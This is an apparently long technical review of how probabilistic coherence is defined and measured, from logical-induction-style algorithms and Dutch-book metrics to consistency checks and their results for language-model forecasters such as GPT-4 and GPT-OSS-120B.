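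The Benford test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first two numbers are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Nobody will probably ever learn the third number's first digit. A program passes if its probabilities for "the *n*th number starts with a 1" approach log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as *n* grows.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the code. The general version of the test therefore covers every sequence of statements whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from flips of a biased coin, and the program being tested has to find the bias itself.

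To price statement number *N*, the 2015 algorithm considers the candidate probabilities 0, 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1. It tests each candidate *P* by pitting short programs against each other. A program Y objects to the candidate by picking out a class of statements that includes number *N*, and a program X replies by narrowing that class. The algorithm then looks at the statements in the narrower class that it has had time to settle and gives the pair a score of

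max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ),

where F is the share of the settled statements that are true, Q is how many there are, and K is the length of a program in bits. A gap between the candidate and the observed share counts for more in a large sample and for less if the objection takes a long program to express. A long reply also raises the score. The algorithm chooses the candidate for which the worst objection, after the best reply, has the lowest score.

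Suppose the true bias is 30%, and some short program Z picks out exactly the statements in the sequence. If the candidate is close to 30%, Z is a good reply to every objection, because no fast program can find a part of the sequence where the share of true statements is very different. If the candidate is 50%, Z is an objection to which no short program is a good reply. The algorithm's estimate therefore approaches 30% as *N* grows.

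Unlike the logical inductor, this algorithm has an explicit limit on its running time, which is proportional to T(*N*) × *N*⁴ × log T(*N*), where T is a time allowance that the designer chooses. But like the logical inductor, it can be very slow to start using a pattern. It considers only programs of at most log *N* bits, so a pattern that takes 100 bits to describe has no effect until about statement number 2¹⁰⁰. The paper gives pseudocode and a proof but does not report running the algorithm.

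The algorithm also does much less to connect statements with each other. It handles provable statements correctly in the limit, so if one keeps adding pairs of "not" to a provable statement, the probabilities approach 1. For a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, the probabilities may never settle. The paper leaves open whether any program with this time limit could pass the general test and also have coherent final probabilities.

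A separate 2016 proposal, inductive coherence, focused on relations between statements. For example, if exactly one of three statements is true, the sum of their probabilities had to approach 1. The logical inductor achieves the aims of both proposals, but its running time has no explicit limit.

### An auction for making decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study choices instead of probabilities. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, such as whether to take a payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π. If nobody can feasibly predict the digit, it is worth 0.5 on average, and the agent should learn to take the 0.6.

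In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward each time, and a rational agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not stay above its actual rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further behind the promises.

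An auction satisfies both conditions. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

Suppose one hypothesis recommends the certain payment of 0.6 and promises 0.6, so it breaks even whenever it wins. A second recommends the digit of π and promises 0.9, so it loses 0.4 on average each time it wins with a full bid. Under one of the paper's allowance rules, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. If the overconfident hypothesis is third on the list, it receives only about 1.6 over the first million rounds, which covers four such losses, so the agent takes the certain payment nearly every time.

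This takes much less computation than a logical inductor. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(*t*) in round *t*, the agent needs time proportional to g(*t*) × q(*t*), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes, provided it grows without limit and is easy to compute. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent can do this in time proportional to g(*t*) alone.

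Part of the saving probably comes from delay, since a small q leaves time to run only a few hypotheses per round. For example, if q is the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of *t*, only about four can run in round one million.

The agent keeps one important feature of a logical inductor. If a fast program can always identify an option that guarantees some minimum reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the average of those minimums. So no one can keep using Dutch books to take its money at a steady rate. The agent also learns the average value of payments that look random to any program with its computing power.

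But it estimates only the reward from the option it chooses and does not assign probabilities to statements in general. The paper leaves open whether a stronger version would produce coherent probabilities and whether the theory can help build better real-world systems. Plugging a logical inductor's probabilities into ordinary decision theory would not give the same result because, as the paper explains, that approach has difficulty determining what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

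### A market without a final proof

The market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose as an alternative to logical induction deals with statements that no finite check can settle. Checking ever larger ranges of numbers does not always help. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is true of the numbers up to 10, up to 100 and up to any other limit, but false of the whole numbers.

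Their solution turns each statement into a game. The holder of a share in "some number has this property" may exchange it for a share in "one of these numbers has this property", choosing any finite list of numbers. The holder of a share in "every number has this property" must accept a share in "all of these numbers have this property" instead, with an opponent choosing the finite list. Play continues until direct calculation can settle the statement, and the share then pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.

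Setting prices is simpler than in the original algorithm. Traders submit separate orders for each statement, and they never order more shares as the price rises. The market maker can therefore price each statement separately, by finding the price at which traders order equal numbers of shares in the statement and its negation. Ten statements require ten short searches instead of a search through quadrillions of price lists. However, a trader trying to correct an inconsistency among several statements has to guess the other prices before placing its orders.

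The price of a statement approaches a dollar if some computable strategy for defending it beats every computable opponent. Some true statements have no such strategy. Their prices still converge, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh do not know to what values. They also show that the final prices cannot all follow the ordinary rules of probability, whereas a logical inductor's final prices provably do.

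They call their construction "a very theoretical framework" and report no program. It still includes every efficient trader, so the simpler price search removes only one source of the heavy computation. They suggest a real market could use an ordinary continuous auction, but warn that defending a statement in the game may take far more computation than attacking it. Traders would then pay less for its shares even if they thought it was true. One remedy they propose is a separate market for game strategies, so that the cost of playing can be added back when someone reads a probability from the price.

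## How is coherence turned into a test of a language model?

A researcher can test a language model's coherence without simulating a market. She can treat the model's probabilities as betting prices, take the bookmaker's side in de Finetti's argument, and calculate how much she would be sure to win. This amount doesn't depend on how events turn out, so she can score forecasts about 2028 before then.

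In a consistency check, researchers ask a model logically related questions and measure how far its answers depart from the relation that coherence requires. They have to write questions that actually have the claimed relation and choose how to measure departures from it.

### Building the questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated the whole procedure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They start with base questions, each with a title, detailed rules for deciding the answer, and a date. Some come from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and language models wrote others from news articles or lists of topics. Questions drawn from the news tend to have the answer "yes", because newspapers mostly report things that happened. The procedure therefore also creates variants, for example by turning a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into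 one about Ford in the United States. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then discards questions with unclear rules, keeping 242 of the more than 500 questions from the two sites.

Next, GPT-4o writes new questions that have a known logical relation to the base questions. For example, one base question asks whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and another asks whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then. GPT-4o combines these into a third question, which asks whether both will happen. The new question must include all the rules of the original two, because the model under test is given it without them.

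Another call to GPT-4o checks that the relation holds. The instructions for checking implications cover several cases that are easy to get wrong. "At least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050", because the inference assumes a figure for the world's population. An epidemic defined as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people implies an epidemic defined as more than 10, but the checker must reject a pair if the second question only makes the definition vaguer.

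The researchers then ask the model each question separately, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. Andrews and Sarkar do the same in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), and point out that this resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in separate sessions. Finally, a program scores each group of answers. Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 groups of questions, 500 for each of ten relations. They also published 3,000 groups built from 900 questions that will be settled by 2028.

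### Ten relations

The table lists the ten relations. P(A) is the probability the model gives to A. All the examples describe one coherent forecast, which gives a 50% chance of rain, a 40% chance of strong wind, and a 30% chance of both.

| Relation | What coherence requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | No rain gets 50%. |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same | "Will rain fall?" gets the same 50% as "Will it rain?" |
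| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | "Rain or snow" gets at least 50%. |
| And | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | Rain and wind together get at most 40%. |
| Or | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) | Rain or wind gets between 50% and 90%. |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Since both get 30%, rain or wind gets 60%. |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Wind without rain gets 10%. |
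| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Wind, given rain, gets 60%. |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | If a power cut gets 10% given rain and wind, all three get 3%. |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) | Wind gets 60% given rain and 20% given no rain, which average to 40%. |

A tester needs several relations because a model can satisfy some of them by giving uninformative answers. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten. It fails "but", because 50% does not equal 50% plus 50%, and it fails both conditional relations, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%.

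A question such as "Given rain, will there be strong wind?" has no answer if it doesn't rain. Paleka and colleagues treat a bet on it as void in that case, so the bettor neither wins nor loses.

### Profit per unit staked

De Finetti's theorem separates coherent models from incoherent ones, but a useful test also has to measure how incoherent a model is. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit a bettor could make from a Dutch book when her total stake is limited to one. Without that limit, she could repeat the bets at fixed prices as often as she liked, so even the slightest incoherence would allow unlimited profit.

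Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to *n* claims. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each claim, which is positive if she buys and negative if she sells. Write ωᵢ = 1 if claim *i* is true in the outcome ω and 0 if it is false. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is

max over stakes with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1 of the minimum over outcomes ω of Σ bᵢ(ωᵢ − pᵢ).

The bettor picks the stakes with the best worst-case result. Finding them is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly if the list of outcomes is not too long.

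The same number is also a distance. It equals

min over coherent lists c of the largest gap |cᵢ − pᵢ|.

This measure is the smallest amount such that moving each of the model's probabilities by at most that amount can make them coherent. To see why, compare the model's list with any one coherent list. If the coherent list gave the true probabilities, the bettor would do best on average by putting her whole stake on the claim where the two lists differ most, and she would expect to win exactly that difference. She therefore cannot guarantee more than the largest difference between the model's list and the closest coherent one. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, shows that she can guarantee that much. Geometrically, the coherent lists fill a solid shape, and the measure is how far outside it the model's list lies.

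Andrews and Sarkar apply this to stock returns. They divide a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges and ask about every event that can be built from those ranges except the certain one and the impossible one, which leaves 14. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's recent standard deviation), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a share in the wide one makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

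For a statement with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, the measure reduces to |p + q − 1| / 2. If a model answers 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor sells half a share in each for a total of 0.55 and later pays out 0.5, making 0.05. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. If a model answers 0.89 and 0.01, the bettor buys half a share in each for a total of 0.45 and later collects 0.5, again making 0.05. The nearest coherent pair is 0.94 and 0.06.

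The score depends on which questions the tester asks. Adding a claim can raise the score but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new claim. Because stakes are capped, the same discrepancy also scores lower when it involves more claims. If a sum of probabilities is off by 0.1 and nothing else is wrong, the score is 0.05 when the sum involves two claims and 0.033 when it involves three. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable.

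### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite in a different way, by letting the prices move as the bettor trades. Their bettor deals with a logarithmic market maker, a program that offers to trade at the model's probabilities and changes its prices after each trade. If she moves the price of a claim from *p* to *r*, she gains log(*r*/*p*) if the claim is true and log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false, using natural logarithms. A negative value is a loss. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that she can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the claims in the group:

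max over new prices r of the minimum over outcomes of the sum of her gains on every claim.

For a statement and its negation, she moves the prices to *r* and 1 − *r*. Her total profit is

- log(r/p) + log(r/(1 − q)) if the statement is true;
- log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/q) if it is false.

Her guarantee is greatest when the two are equal, which happens when

r/(1 − r) = √( p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) ).

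Substituting this back gives the closed form

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

If the model answers 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551 and is sure of a profit of 0.010. If it answers 0.89 and 0.01, she moves them to about 0.966 and 0.034 and is sure of 0.057, more than five times as much. Most of the difference comes from the price of 0.01, which more than triples, because a logarithmic market maker pays according to the ratio of the new price to the old one.

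The same formula gives the guaranteed profit for two wordings of one question, with 1 − *q* replaced by the second wording's probability. If a model answers 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, the bettor moves both prices to 0.555 and is guaranteed a profit of 0.095. The formula also applies to the conditional relation, where it compares the product P(A) × P(B given A) with P(A and B). If a model gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.35 to these three questions, the product is 0.25 and the guaranteed profit is about 0.012. For the other seven relations, a program finds the profit numerically because the algebra becomes unwieldy.

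Paleka and colleagues count a group as a violation when the metric is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The threshold is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1. A model that answers 0.99 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation scores about 0.016 and fails, although the two answers add up to only 1.04.

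### A statistical measure and a log-odds measure

The same researchers also use what they call a frequentist metric. It starts from an imaginary forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it 400 times for each question, and reports how often the event occurred. Her answers would not fit together exactly, because each is an estimate from a limited sample. The metric measures how far a model's answers are from fitting, relative to the error that such a forecaster would make. For a statement and its negation, it is

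|p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A violation is a value above 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for 400 runs. The imaginary forecaster would exceed that about once in a hundred times. The figure of 400 runs sets how strict the test is and is not an estimate of how much any real model's answers vary.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests a relation like "expected evidence" in which the model must work out a hidden fact from records. For example, an inspection log may point to one of three faults. The model answers seven questions in separate sessions: how likely some event X is, how likely each fault is, and how likely X is given each fault. Potash compares the direct answer with the one that the other six imply:

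residual = logit P(X) − logit Σ P(z) × P(X given z),

where the sum runs over the possible faults *z*, and logit *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model gives the faults 50%, 30% and 20%, and gives X a probability of 80%, 40% and 30% under each. These imply 58% for X. If the direct answer is 60%, the residual is about 0.08.

Potash uses only questions whose correct probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the correct probabilities were closer to 0 or 1, a model could pass by answering every question with a probability near 0 or 1, and the test would show little about how the model combines probabilities.

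The table applies all four measures to the two pairs of answers. For log-odds, it compares the probability the model gave the statement with one minus the probability it gave the negation.

| Measure | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum from 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.30 |
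| Difference in log-odds | 0.41 | 2.50 |

If a model gives a disaster a 1% chance in answer to one question and implies 11% in answer to another, the fair insurance premium is eleven times as high under the second answer. Going from 50% to 40% lowers the premium by only a fifth. Profit per unit staked gives both pairs of probabilities the same score, which Paleka and colleagues find counterintuitive.

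But with measures that stress the extremes, a few overconfident answers can dominate an average. For example, the arbitrage metric is infinite if a model answers 1 to both a statement and its negation. Potash replaces every answer below 0.01 or above 0.99 with the nearer of those two values. Depending on the model, between 6.6% and 9.6% of answers were at or beyond these limits. The profit per unit staked can never exceed 0.5 for a pair, so it is safer for averaging over many questions. The arbitrage metric is more informative when small probabilities matter.

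### Why nobody can check everything

A set of answers can pass every check that compares only a few of them and still be incoherent as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election that only one of them can win. Any two of these answers are coherent together, because the third candidate could have no chance. The three together are incoherent, because a bettor who sells a third of a share in each candidate at these prices collects 0.5 and pays out at most 0.33.

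One remedy is to test all the answers at once, using a linear program that lists every possible outcome. This works for the stock questions, because four ranges for one day give only four outcomes. Four days give 256, and thirty days would give about 10¹⁸, which is far too many to list.

There is probably no method that can always check coherence quickly. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to every statement in a list, where the statements are built with "and", "or" and "not". Its answers are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the best-known of the problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. Computer scientists have no fast method that solves every NP-complete problem, and most doubt that one exists. Checking coherence is also NP-complete, so a tester who could always do it quickly could solve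 every other NP-complete problem quickly.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, responds by limiting the bettor. A bettor of level *k* may combine at most *k* claims, and a rule from a fixed list must connect them. At level 2 she can bet on a statement and its negation, or on one claim that the model has priced in two formats. At level 3 she can also use a claim of the form "A and B", or a chain such as "X is higher than Y, Y is higher than Z, so X is higher than Z". Her best guaranteed profit can only grow as the level rises, and when *k* reaches the total number of claims, it equals the full measure:

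profit at level 2 ≤ profit at level 3 ≤ … ≤ profit with no limit.

Dragonevskiy calls this a ladder. For any fixed *k*, the amount of checking grows only polynomially with the number of claims. A hundred claims contain 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of truth values. An unrestricted bettor might have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for the same claims, or about 10³⁰.

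Each higher level can detect some incoherence that the level below misses. If a model gives each of many rival candidates a chance of 1/*k*, any *k* of these probabilities add up to 1 and pass, while any *k* + 1 add up to more than 1 and fail. The ten relations of Paleka and colleagues each join two to four claims, so they belong to the lower levels.

The claim about speed depends on the tester already knowing which combinations of truth values are possible within each group. She knows this if she built the statements from templates. If the statements are arbitrary, finding out whether even one complicated statement can be true may be as hard as the original problem.

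Dragonevskiy's paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author. The mathematics behind the ladder is mostly standard, and he presents it as such. He claims as new the match between limited bettors and known approximations to full coherence, and the consequence that a reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only by degrees. He credits logical induction with anticipating the use of bettors with limited computing power to judge a reasoner. But Garrabrant and colleagues allow any strategy that a polynomial-time program can carry out over an endless series of days, whereas a level-*k* bettor faces one set of prices once. She can find a real violation in a finite set of answers, while no finite record can show a violation of the logical induction criterion.

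### Relations that do not hold

In a consistency check, any mismatch counts against the model, so a faulty question can look like incoherence. Paleka and colleagues give a SpaceX question as an example of their format. Its title asks whether the company will land people on Mars before 2030, but its rules accept a landing up to December 31, 2030. If one related question followed the title and another followed the rules, a model could reasonably give them probabilities that don't fit together.

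GPT-4o both writes the related questions and checks them, so it may fail to catch its own misreadings. Potash took one set of claims from HoVer, an existing dataset whose claims each combine several facts. One model split the claims into parts and replaced the real names with invented ones, then checked the results. A model from a different company checked the claims that passed. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the risk of misreadings by using numerical ranges, whose relations are certain, but their questions are less like those people usually ask.

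Sentences with "if" cause a harder problem. In propositional logic, "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" is true whenever it doesn't rain. If there is a 10% chance of rain, and rain would lead to a cancellation one time in five, the logical statement has a probability of 92%. Most people would answer 20%, because they consider only rainy days. A model that also answers 20% matches the ordinary meaning of the question but fails a check based on the logical reading. Dragonevskiy therefore left such sentences out of his main measure.

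Wording alone can also affect how a model handles negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested how well models judged whether one statement about likelihood follows from another. Average accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for five positive forms of the question. It fell to 29.2% for "Does it not follow that …?", below the 50% expected from guessing, but was at least 48.8% for each of four other negative forms. These were yes-or-no questions rather than probability estimates, but the results suggest that a failed negation check may reflect a confusing sentence. A tester can guard against this by writing the negation in more than one way.

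### Pairings nobody would ask about

Coherence applies to any two claims, even unrelated ones, but a model may give a strange answer when asked about a strange combination. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, a language model scores 2,000 possible combinations from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the 200 with the highest scores are kept for each relation. Donald Trump's election can sensibly be paired with American economic growth, but not with the men's deadlift record.

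The researchers wrote each combined question as one natural question instead of joining the two original questions with "and" or "or". Joining them would have preserved the rules exactly, but the unusual format might have changed how models answer. The natural phrasing makes the test more realistic but gives GPT-4o more chances to get the rules wrong.

### Random variation

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get 48% on one run and 50% on the next. None of the measures here can be negative, so random variation raises the average score even when the errors cancel out. Averaging a model's answers before scoring them reduces this effect. Andrews and Sarkar found little random variation in the model they studied most, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time. Rounding mattered even less,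 because they asked for four decimal places, which can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

Repeating a question word for word may understate how much a model's answers vary. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares five attempts at one wording with one attempt at each of five equivalent wordings. Models looked significantly less reliable with the different wordings in 11 of 12 settings, by up to 11.3 percentage points. The comparison is of right and wrong answers, but probabilities could shift in the same way.

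Potash uses rewording to separate random variation from persistent incoherence, the disagreement that remains once that variation is removed. He asks some questions in three wordings and calculates the residual for each. Let *s*² be the variance of the residuals across the three wordings, averaged over all questions. Let *m* be a question's mean residual. Then

persistent residual = √( average of m² − s²/3 ),

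or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. The subtraction is necessary because a mean of three noisy numbers is rarely exactly zero. If a model had no persistent incoherence and *s* were 0.5, the average of *m*² would still be about 0.083, which is *s*²/3.

This approach treats a change of answer between wordings as noise. The paraphrase check of Paleka and colleagues counts it as a violation, since coherence requires equal answers to equivalent questions. A tester has to decide which treatment suits her purpose. Someone who plans to average many answers cares mostly about the incoherence that remains after averaging, but a user who asks once is also affected by the noise.

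### Readouts that disagree

A readout is the way a researcher obtains a probability from a model. Andrews and Sarkar ask the model to write the probability as a number. Dragonevskiy takes the probabilities the model assigns to possible first words of its answer, such as "yes" and "no", and calculates the share that belongs to "yes". He used three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian.

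Three faults in these readouts produced plausible numbers without any error message. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labeled an option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run. A template for models that reason before answering took up the position where the answer should have appeared. The answers to the numbered choice barely correlated with those in the other two formats, and they flipped when he added an irrelevant opening sentence.

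Dragonevskiy excluded a group of questions if less than half of the model's probability fell on recognizable answers. This safeguard caught none of the three faults on its own, because a model can put nearly all its probability on recognizable answers that the researcher then misreads. He found the faults by comparing the probabilities he obtained for the same claim in different formats, and he based his later comparison on the two formats that worked.

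## How coherent are language models' probabilities?

Language models' probabilities are usually incoherent, by amounts that vary widely. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on the same questions. The best model's answers were on average 0.2 percentage points away from a coherent set of probabilities, and the worst model's were 20 points away. A model's result also depends heavily on how the tester phrases the questions and obtains the probabilities.

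### Early tests on chess, forecasts and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for mistakes in systems whose answers no person is skilled enough to check. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Some positions should have equal ratings. For example, a position is worth the same before and after a player's only legal move, and rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value when there are no pawns and nobody can castle.

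Leela's ratings before and after a forced move differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions. The researchers also compared 200,000 boards without pawns to their rotations and reflections, and the largest difference in rating exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the boards. Differences above 0.5 were rare, at 0.01% for forced moves and 0.09% for rotations and reflections, but some were blunders that a beginner could spot. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero once Black had played it. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

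The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The table gives the share of strong violations.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
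| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction, such as a world record that cannot get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first three checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Its 58.8% rate of strong violations on Bayes' rule is high partly because of the scoring. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation. A model that gives A 50%, B 40%, A given B 60% and B given A 40% is at the threshold, because 0.4 × 0.6 is 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.20. To get the same score on the negation check, the probabilities of a statement and its negation have to sum to 0.2 more or less than 1.

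Fluri and colleagues also tried to reduce negation violations by prompting GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Bayes' rule violations rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, which the researchers did not consider significant. They took these results as a small piece of evidence that a model can improve on one relation without becoming more consistent in general.

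The legal tests used yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects and to altered versions of them with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5%, it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The researchers suggest the rate was low because each case had only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. A different model, which judged human rights cases from longer descriptions, was less stable. When the researchers reworded the fact it gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped.

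### Errors that resemble people's

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for patterns in the errors. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B).

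Psychologists had already found that people's answers make such sums too high when more terms are added than subtracted. The sum is close to zero when equal numbers of terms are added and subtracted, above zero when there is one extra added term, and about twice as high when there are two. The models' answers followed the same pattern.

Answers pulled toward 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, but for each probability θ it outputs 0.8θ + 0.1. If rain has a probability of 50%, wind without rain 10%, and rain or wind 60%, the model outputs 50%, 18% and 58%. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 68%, which is 10 points too high.

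Some checks cannot detect this pull. The probabilities of a statement and its negation move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so they still add up to 1. The relation P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) also still holds, because the added constants cancel.

The models' answers fit two rival theories from psychology. One, the Bayesian sampler, treats a probability judgment as an estimate from a few imagined examples, combined with a prior expectation that pulls it toward 50%. In the other, the pull comes from random errors in reading the examples. Zhu and Griffiths favor the sampler because next-word prediction, the task language models are trained on, can be described mathematically as a form of Bayesian inference, but their explanation is a conjecture. The larger models in their test had smaller errors, though none was fully coherent.

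### Fifteen models on stock returns

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposed using de Finetti's theorem to evaluate and train language models. Andrews and Sarkar then tested models this way on 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. In each question, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They scored the 14 answers for each pair together, by the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make against them.

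GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average profit, at 0.0021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.1994, so its answers were only slightly more coherent than answering 50% to every question. A model that did that would score 0.25, because a bettor could sell a quarter of a share in each of the four basic ranges, collect 0.5 and pay out 0.25.

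The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while their profits varied by a factor of almost 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in accuracy. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean they were identical). GPT-OSS-120B could not have seen the actual returns in training, because OpenAI released it before the test period, but some of the other models may have, which could improve their accuracy scores.

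Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about single trading days two, five and ten years after the original dates. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, roughly four times the profit for the next day. It will be years before anyone can score the accuracy of these forecasts.

All these numbers come from one narrow kind of question. A model can largely answer such questions by counting how often past returns fell in each range, but it can't do that for a question about an election or a new law.

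### More connections between questions

Measured incoherence rose when the questions connected two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about each stock and 16 about the two together, such as whether both would fall sharply. Including the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the basic test.

Part of that increase could come from having more questions, so the researchers compared sets of eight questions with different amounts of overlap. Every set included the four ranges for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four questions split one of those ranges according to what stock B did, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In a "dispersed" set, each of the other four questions covered part of a different range, so the only requirement was that its probability not exceed that range's.

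The average profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison of one stock over two days, it was 0.0021 higher. The number of questions cannot explain these differences. But the differences don't show that the model answers linked questions worse, because it received each question separately, without any indication of which others the researchers would group with it. The probabilities in a linked set must satisfy one more equation, so errors that would go unnoticed in a dispersed set produce a profit.

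### Two readouts of the same model

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model from Alibaba. Jev reads a text and a question and returns a probability instead of a written answer. Businesses can use such a system to decide automatically whether to flag a claim or pass a case to a person.

The test used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For example, a sentence might entail another sentence, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the researchers asked two separate questions, such as "Is it true that the label is entailment?" and "Is it true that the label is not entailment?" This gave 480 pairs of answers, and the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

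They measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways. The first-token readout used its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, and the second readout used the probabilities it wrote as numbers.

| System and readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 of 480 | 31 of 480 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 of 480 | 4 of 480 |
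| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

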